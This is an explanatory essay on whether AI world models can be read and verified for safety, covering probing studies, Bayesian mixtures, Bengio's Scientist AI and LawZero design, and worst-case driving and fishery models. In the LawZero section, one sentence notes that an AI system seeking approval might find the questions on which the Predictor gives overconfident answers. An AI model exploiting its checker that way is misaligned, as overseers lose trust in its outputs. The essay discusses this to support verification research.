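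Two journeys that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination can continue in the same ways. The second column of the table shows how often each network's predictions followed this rule. The remaining columns show the share of routes that were valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

| Trained on | Same place treated alike | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
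|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The first network seems to have recovered from very few detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, 66% of its routes were valid. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so about two-thirds of journeys would have had no detour. The network trained on random wandering did much better, which agrees with Xu's finding that varied training data help a model under new policies. But the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its directions still had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above one another.

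Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They searched for a formula that matched the network's force predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time when they applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

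The Othello networks showed a similar pattern. When the researchers trained one to output the board, it often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. It had apparently learned enough of the board to do its original task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the planetary failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. They also varied how many past positions the network received. With two positions, a probe recovered the gravitational force almost exactly ($R^2$ about 0.999). With 100, it recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly.

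The network with 100 positions predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. So the more accurate model was further from Newton's law. An ellipse describes an undisturbed orbit well, but it would predict a spacecraft's path poorly if the spacecraft fired its engine. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to be more accurate after such changes, although they did not test this.

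High held-out accuracy shows that a system does well on one kind of question, but many different internal models can produce the same answers. Success on a new task that depends on the same underlying facts, such as rerouting after a detour, is much stronger evidence that the internal model is correct.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have an accurate model of its environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state and receives goals, each of which is a sequence of up to $n$ steps or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least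 $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Suppose we want to know the probability $P$ that a low fish stock recovers after a year without fishing. We offer the agent two goals and let its first action decide which one it pursues. Both goals concern the next 100 years that start with a low stock and have no fishing. One is for the stock to recover in at most $k$ of those years, and the other is for it to recover in more than $k$. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we vary $k$ and the agent's choice switches near 30, then $P$ is about 0.3. We only need to see the first action, so we don't have to wait for the outcome.

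Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.3$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07, and this bound shrinks as the agent learns to achieve longer goals. The bound is looser, relative to the probability, for rare events. With the same $n$ and $\delta$ but $P = 0.001$, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so a capable agent might have learned almost nothing about an unlikely disaster.

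Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It worked well on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is good only at goals it can reach in the next step. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe.

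The theorem is consistent with the Manhattan and planet results, because those networks were good at one task and the theorem requires competence at many. Richens and colleagues also think it could help with safety proposals that need an accurate world model, such as that of Dalrymple and colleagues. The world model extracted from an agent would become more accurate as agents became more capable.

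But the extracted model is just a table of probabilities, and even the small test environment needs 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries. An economy described by 50 yes-or-no facts would have about a million billion states. Nothing in the table corresponds to a growth rate or a household's plans, and a person has to supply the list of states before the extraction starts. An auditor could not read such a table, although a verifier could use it, so it would be close to the black-box simulator at level 1 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking. The theorem also does not show whether or how the agent uses this information when it plans.

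### Weather and games

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, forecasts about as well as traditional physics-based models or better. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to it in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. The autoencoder described GraphCast's activity at each of 40,962 points on the globe using at most 32 of 4,096 features. Some features followed the time of day or the seasons. Two followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not one of GraphCast's inputs, though the link is only a correlation. Others followed the model's own grid and had little to do with the weather.

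The best feature for tropical cyclones had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. F1 combines the share of cyclone locations that are detected with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. When MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened the cyclone feature, GraphCast predicted a stronger storm, with winds and pressures that were still physically consistent. The features don't capture everything GraphCast computes, so they also had to add back the activity that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, to keep its loss from disturbing the forecast.

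The features also depend on the random starting point of training. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast from different starting points, and the best cyclone feature scored anywhere from 0.35 to 0.51. In all five, information about a storm's position and strength was spread over several features, so a name like "the cyclone feature" is misleading. In GraphCast's later layers, the best feature matched the storm's position six hours ahead better than its current position, a sign that the forecast was taking shape there. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) attributes some of the weaknesses of standard autoencoders to their simple design, which can produce features that duplicate each other or mix several physical mechanisms.

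World models of video games are easier to read. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two networks that had learned to simulate Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the state of the game nearly as well as more flexible probes, and interventions indicated that the networks used this information, with correlations above 0.95. These games have only a few moving objects, and the researchers knew what they were. According to *RolloutFaith* (2026), existing tests do not follow how a single change to a world model's internal state affects later predictions. That gap matters for checking any plan with many steps.

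### NeuroCogMap and human choices

Researchers can also use internal activity to find ways to improve a readable model. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for human choices in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They took features from sparse autoencoders trained on language models and grouped those that responded to similar tasks. In one model, this produced 270 groups, each with a short description such as "entity recall".

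Sun and colleagues then studied the two-stage game in which Centaur's players chose spaceships. Under the standard theory, people mix planning with repeating choices that were rewarded. The researchers picked out participants whose choices a language model predicted better than this theory did, and looked at which groups of features were involved. The descriptions pointed to tracking outcomes, accounting for uncertainty and switching between strategies. One AI agent used these descriptions to propose strategies, and another added them to the theory as code.

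| Model | Score, 206 participants | Score, 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Revised from choices alone | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Revised from choices and internal activity | 262.45 | 465.95 |

The scores are Akaike information criteria (lower is better) on data the search had not used. The version that used only choices had the same agents and search budget, so the internal activity seems to have helped. But the gain was small. If the scores are averages per person, as their size suggests, the revised theory raised the typical probability assigned to each actual choice by roughly one percentage point.

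The internal activity also explained only part of the language models' behaviour. Across five other psychology experiments, its correlation with how well the models fitted each participant ranged from 0.21 to 0.60, so it accounted for about 4% to 36% of the variation in fit. An auditor would still have to rely on the revised theory, which people can read and test, rather than on the map of the language model that inspired it.

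### Reading the world model as a route to alignment

The forum post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that people could align an advanced AI (make it pursue what they intend) if they could fully read and edit its world model, even without understanding its plans or values. An AI that models people well should have concepts for things that are hard to define in a training objective, such as what someone meant by an instruction. People could find such a concept and train the AI to pursue it, or they could keep only the world model and build a new agent around it.

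The post gives two reasons why the world model should be easier to read than the rest of the AI. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that useful concepts such as "tree" reflect patterns in the world, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. The second is that many parts of the AI need to look things up in the world model, so it should store everything in a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once.

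Current evidence for a consistent format is poor, as the post acknowledges. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it still left out the tower when the topic was Rome. The networks trained on Manhattan and planetary orbits also look like patchworks. The post predicts that more capable AI will have unified world models. Richens and colleagues' theorem partly supports this, since it shows that broadly capable agents must have the information, but it does not show that they store it in one place or in one format.

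Some commenters doubted that networks would contain the right concepts. A network may contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and its training affects which ones. One commenter was optimistic about finding the concept of a chair but not concepts of human values. People may also lack a concept that the network relies on. In the planetary study, Liu and colleagues knew to probe for force because Newton had already discovered it. Nobody has a similar list of concepts to probe for in a model of an economy, and if an autoencoder found an unfamiliar pattern in one, people would still have to work out what it meant.

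The post's plan depends on reading the world model completely, so partial explanations are a problem for it. Most successful explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). A feature that locates cyclones with a score of 0.5 is useful to a meteorologist, but with that much left unexplained, a safety auditor could miss what they most need to find.

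Even a good explanation may fail on new inputs. Richens and colleagues note that probes and autoencoders may need retraining whenever the network or its environment changes. In the Manhattan example, the probe found the right intersection more than 90% of the time during ordinary journeys, but someone relying on that figure would not have known that a single detour could make the network fail.

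## Representing what the model cannot predict

A network that fails after one detour gives no warning beforehand. A readable model can provide one if it represents what it cannot predict. Modellers can represent this by spreading probability over many readable theories, or by listing possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities.

### Weighing rival theories

Suppose two biologists disagree about a fish stock under a fixed yearly catch. Under theory A, the stock has an 80% chance of rising in any year, and under theory B the chance is 40%. A manager with no reason to prefer either gives each a weight of 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

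$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(T)\,P(D \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(D \mid T')}$$

Here $T$ is a theory, $D$ is the data, $P(T)$ is the theory's weight before the data are observed (its prior) and $P(T \mid D)$ is its weight afterwards (its posterior). If the stock rises, theory A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.67. After a second rise, the weight is 0.8. The forecast for the third year is the weighted average of the two theories' forecasts, so the chance of another rise is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 72%.

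Averaging over theories costs little accuracy if the record is long. Let $w$ be the prior of one theory, $\nu(D)$ the probability that it gives to the whole record, and $\xi(D)$ the probability given by the mixture of all the theories. The mixture's probability is a sum of positive terms, one of which is $w\,\nu(D)$, so it cannot be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives a bound that *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives in the same way:

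$$-\ln \xi(D) \;\le\; -\ln \nu(D) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

For a theory with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the last term is 6.9, so the mixture's total log loss is at most 6.9 higher than that theory's, however long the record is. Over 10,000 predictions, this is at most 0.0007 per prediction. Over 20 yearly predictions, it could be as much as 0.35 each, which would lower the typical probability given to the actual outcome by 29%. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out, this kind of bound holds for any sequence of events, even if every theory is wrong. But it only compares the mixture with the theories in it, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may too.

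Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* shows that if one of the theories is true, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The expected number of forecasts that differ from the true probabilities by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon^2$, where $w$ is the prior probability of the true theory. If $w$ is 1 in 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 10 percentage points, that is about 690 forecasts. A system that forecasts every minute could make that many in a day, but the fishery manager makes one a year. Hutter's bounds on decision quality also assume that actions do not affect what happens next, which is rarely true of policy decisions.

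### Caution when theories disagree

Averaging can make a dangerous plan look acceptable. Suppose three theories remain after the manager has seen the data:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the plan causes harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 50% | 0.040 |
| C | 0.02 | 80% | 0.016 |

The average chance of harm is 6.5%, so a manager who tolerates 10% would approve the plan, even though the chance is 50% if theory B is true.

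Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. In a vote, that member may lose. Always following the most pessimistic member avoids this, but then a very implausible theory can block any plan. The researchers propose choosing the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm. In the table this is theory B, so the manager would treat the chance of harm as 50% and reject the plan.

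They prove that, given enough data, the theory chosen this way predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The proof assumes independent observations from an unchanging process and a prior above zero for the true theory. It does not show how much data is enough. For other kinds of data, they give limits that hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally loosens the limit.

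This rule also helps an auditor, because every rejected plan comes with one readable theory that explains the rejection. If the theory is absurd, the auditor can say why.

### Scientist AI

Nobody can list every theory of an economy, so a computer has to search for good ones. In sequential Monte Carlo, the computer keeps a large collection of candidate theories, updates their weights by Bayes' rule as new data arrive, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. A generative flow network builds a theory piece by piece, for instance by adding one causal link at a time. Training adjusts the network until it produces each theory with a probability proportional to its posterior probability, so a theory with a posterior of 0.2 appears twice as often as one with 0.1. Dalrymple and colleagues note that both methods become more accurate with more computing power. To keep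 the results readable, they suggest favouring theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a whole AI system built on this idea. A world model generates causal theories, each with a weight, and a neural network called the "inference machine" answers questions by approximating the weighted average over all the theories. The paper compares this division to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. The theories can also generate unlimited practice data for the network, including situations that are rare in real records.

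The search may miss a good theory. The paper compares this to trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where the searcher cannot rule out a higher peak in a place they have not visited. It suggests adding every theory that scientists have already proposed, so that the system at least considers those. When the paper appeared, researchers had tried generative flow networks only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to write.

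The paper claims that Scientist AI could be much more interpretable than a single large network and predict as well or better. Its theories would be readable, but the paper accepts that the inference machine's answers to particular questions will generally remain uninterpretable, because it is often unclear how the machine got from the theories to a forecast. Similarly, a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water cannot fully explain a quick guess about where it will go. A user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

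Whether the theories stay short enough to read depends partly on the amount of data. The proposed prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of length, so a theory 1,000 bits longer than its rival needs a log-likelihood at least 693 higher to overtake it. With 300 quarters of national accounts, the longer theory would have to make the actual figures about ten times as probable per quarter on average, whereas an average gain of 0.0007 per record is enough with a million records of customers' choices. The prior would therefore strongly favour short theories of a national economy but would do little to keep theories short on large datasets. In the program searches for models of learning, the most accurate programs were also too long to read easily.

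### LawZero's account

Bengio's team is developing Scientist AI at LawZero, a research organisation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design formally. The system rewrites most of its training text as records of who claimed what. For example, a false sentence about fish stocks becomes a true statement that a certain newspaper printed it on a certain date. A network called the Predictor then estimates whether the claim itself is true.

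For a hard question, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language. The Predictor gives each one a probability and combines them into an answer. A final check withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

*The Scientist AI*, a less technical account by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls this a bottleneck because predictions must pass through a causal model that people can inspect. However, the formal design also lets the Predictor answer without the Explainer. Even when the Predictor uses the intermediate statements, a neural network supplies their probabilities, so an auditor could follow every step of the argument and still not know why one step received 90% and another 60%.

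The formal account also argues that, with enough training, the Predictor will rarely assign a probability much higher than the exact Bayesian one. For example, it should rarely give more than 95% to a statement whose exact probability is below 90%. This claim concerns the questions people typically ask, so a few questions could still get overconfident answers, and an AI system searching for approval might find them. LawZero leaves deliberately misleading questions to later work. It has also specified what the rewriting of training text must achieve, but has not given a finished method.

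### Too many theories, or none that is right

A model made up of a thousand readable theories is not itself readable. Suppose each theory takes a page, and an auditor reads the ten that carry 95% of the weight. If none of the ten predicts harm from a plan, the average chance of harm is at most 5%, because the other 990 theories carry only 5% of the weight. A manager who tolerates only a 1% chance of harm would need the auditor to keep reading. A computer can run all 1,000 theories and pick out those that predict harm from this plan. That helps greatly with one decision, but the auditor still would not know whether the theories that predict no harm are sensible.

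A bigger problem is that all the theories may be wrong. Return to the two biologists, and suppose that the stock really has a 65% chance of rising each year. After 100 years with 65 rises and 35 falls, the odds in favour of theory A over theory B are

$$\frac{0.8^{65} \times 0.2^{35}}{0.4^{65} \times 0.6^{35}} = \frac{2^{65}}{3^{35}} \approx 737$$

The manager would be 99.9% sure of a theory that is wrong by 15 percentage points. More data would make the manager even surer of it, because Bayes' rule only compares the theories with one another. Bengio and colleagues explain that, in general, the weight moves to the theories closest to the truth on data like those observed.

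LawZero's design assumes that at least one of its candidate models is correct. In support, Bengio and colleagues note that computer programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. But under a prior that halves with each bit, a correct model a million bits long would start with so little weight that the earlier bound would allow the mixture about 693,000 units of extra loss. No economic record is long enough to make up for that. The design also assumes that the causes of future events have already operated in the past. This is reasonable for physics, but less so for an economy in which AI systems have just begun to do most of the trading. Bengio and colleagues accept that even the exact Bayesian answer can be mistaken, and say that their safety theorem does not settle whether that answer recognises the relevant dangers.

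*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) considers what a statistician should do when a set of models captures some aspects of a process but is unlikely to include a true model. One option is to enlarge the set by allowing any behavior in the part of the process that nobody understands.

### Listing what people may do

A nondeterministic model lists what may happen without giving probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way. The verifier then has to check every case.

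*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of at most one death per billion hours of driving. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. A simulator would not solve the problem, because it could be accurate for one version of the software but wrong about how other drivers react to an odd manoeuvre by the next version.

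They instead calculated how much space a car needs so that it cannot hit the car in front, whatever that driver does within stated limits. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as the limits allow while the car behind is still speeding up. The gap must then be at least

$$d = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time, $a$ is its greatest acceleration during that time, $b$ is how hard it then brakes, and $B$ is the hardest that the front car may brake. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front car covers.

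Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 = 97.25 metres to stop. The gap it needs then depends on what the driver in front may do. The last column is calculated for cars 5 metres long.

| Hardest braking by the car in front | Its stopping distance | Gap needed | Cars per lane per hour |
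|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 78 m | 19 m | 3,700 |
| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 58 m | 1,400 |
| No limit | 0 m | 97 m | 880 |

If a model could reliably predict that the driver in front would brake at no more than 4 m/s², a gap of 19 metres would be enough. Without that prediction, the car has to allow for braking at 8 m/s², which requires a gap 39 metres longer and reduces the road's capacity by more than half.

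In return, the model is easy to read. A reader can check the gap with a calculator and see which assumption to question. The car can also calculate a limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one, so the work does not grow with the number of possible combinations of cars. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) turns the distance rules into formal theorems, including one for cars that meet head-on.

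However, the proof fails if the driver in front brakes harder than the assumed limit. A nondeterministic model therefore still predicts what people will never do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these limits, because without them a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They aim only to ensure that the car never causes a crash, because on a busy motorway it cannot stop other vehicles from driving into it.

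### Coarse models that leave nothing out

The size of a fish stock can take infinitely many values, so a verifier cannot check them one at a time. It can use a coarser model instead, which is a sound abstraction if it allows everything the detailed model can do. In the simplest version, whenever one detailed state can lead to another, the coarse state covering the first can lead to a coarse state covering the second.

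Suppose the growth rate in the earlier fishery, with $K = 10$ and a yearly catch of 0.7, is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.5 and may change from year to year. A model that uses ranges in place of exact values is called an interval model. We can divide the stock into three bands, below 4, from 4 to 6, and from 6 to 10. A stock of 4 grows by at least 0.3 × 4 × 0.6 = 0.72, so after the catch it is at least 4.02. Higher stocks in the middle band end the year higher still, so a stock in that band either stays there or moves to the top band. A stock of 6 likewise ends the year at 6.02 or more, so a stock in the top band stays there. This proves that a stock of 5 will never fall below 4.

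A coarser model may still be sound but raise false alarms. If one band covered every stock from 2 to 6, the verifier could no longer prove that a stock of 5 is safe under the same plan, because it would have to allow for a stock of 2, which can fall to 1.78. Narrower bands fix this but require more checking. They do not help if the assumed range of growth rates is wrong. For example, a catch of 0.7 would eventually empty the fishery if the growth rate fell to 0.25.

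Modellers can also give ranges for probabilities, an approach called imprecise probability. Suppose biologists think the yearly chance of a collapse is between 0.1% and 1%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one collapse is then between 2% and 18%. A mixture that gave equal weight to the two ends would give 10%, which is more precise than the biologists' estimate supports. With the range, a cautious verifier would use the upper end, 18%. But ranges can become too wide to be useful over long periods. Over 200 years, this one would be 18% to 87%.

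Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both uncertainty that people can express as a probability and uncertainty that they cannot, known as Knightian uncertainty. Scientist AI uses ordinary probabilities, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it is still an open question whether these are neutral enough between theories.

### Measuring the error of a learned abstraction

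In the fishery, a person chose the bands and could prove that the bands left nothing out. When an algorithm learns the coarse model from data, it may group together situations that are not alike. Suppose a delivery robot has collisions on 1% of its trips through one part of a warehouse and 3% of its trips through another. A model that treats both parts as the same place and predicts 2% is off by one percentage point in each. This difference is the model's abstraction error, and a verifier can allow for it if given an upper limit on its size.

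*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes existing estimates of such limits as conservative. These estimates often assume that the agent has explored everywhere or that its data will not change. In the paper's example, a robot trained mainly in the central corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data include none of the forklifts that drive there. The paper proposes updating the error limits as the robot moves, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data.

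A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. It treats world models the way the driving model treats drivers, giving them no weights and rejecting a change that fails under any one of them. This avoids the false confidence of the 100-year example if the set includes a model close enough to the truth. The original methods need a lot of data and work only for small problems. A 2026 study extended the theory to deep neural networks, but according to the paper, no practical algorithm yet uses the learned world model to choose actions.

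### Economies and users who can be persuaded

The same approach is harder to apply to an economy, because people can act in many more ways than the car in front can. Consider a bank that owes its depositors £100 million, holds £20 million in cash and has lent out the rest. The bank can pay its depositors if they withdraw at most 15% of their money in a month. But if they could all withdraw everything at once, the bank would be safe only if it made no loans. As with the car, someone has to choose a limit, and a limit of 15% would exclude bank runs, which are among the events that people most want the model to cover.

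Separate limits for each person also don't account for individual differences cancelling out. Suppose each of 1,000 households may spend 10% more or 10% less than usual. In the worst case they all cut back together, and total spending falls by 10%. If each household were independently and equally likely to do either, total spending would typically change by only about 0.3%. A verifier that allows for the worst case would therefore cover a fall about 30 times larger than the typical change. Modellers could add a limit on total spending, which would be narrower and just as easy to read. But they would have to base it on past data, and total spending may move outside it when policy changes.

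LawZero's final check requires that an action be no worse than doing nothing. This works only if the model limits how much the action can change what people do. If the model treats any human behavior as possible, disaster is possible whether or not the AI acts, and the comparison cannot distinguish a harmless plan from a dangerous one.

People may also react to the forecasts, as with the app that forecasts motorway traffic. If an AI system announces that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. If it announces that the bank is sound, that may also come true. Bengio and colleagues treat each announcement as an action and have the Predictor estimate what would happen after each one. If several forecasts would come true once announced, a separate program chooses among them by rules that people have checked. This makes the choice visible,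 but the Predictor still has to predict accurately how depositors would react.

A model that includes every possible reaction of a single user to a persuasive message would rule out almost any message, since the user might do something harmful after reading it. A more promising option is to limit what the user can do. If the fishery's licence caps the yearly catch at 0.7, the earlier proof holds whatever the AI persuades the manager to believe. The model can then include every possible reaction, because the manager cannot exceed the cap. This protects the fishery, but no licence covers everything else the manager may do, such as voting, investing money and talking to other people.
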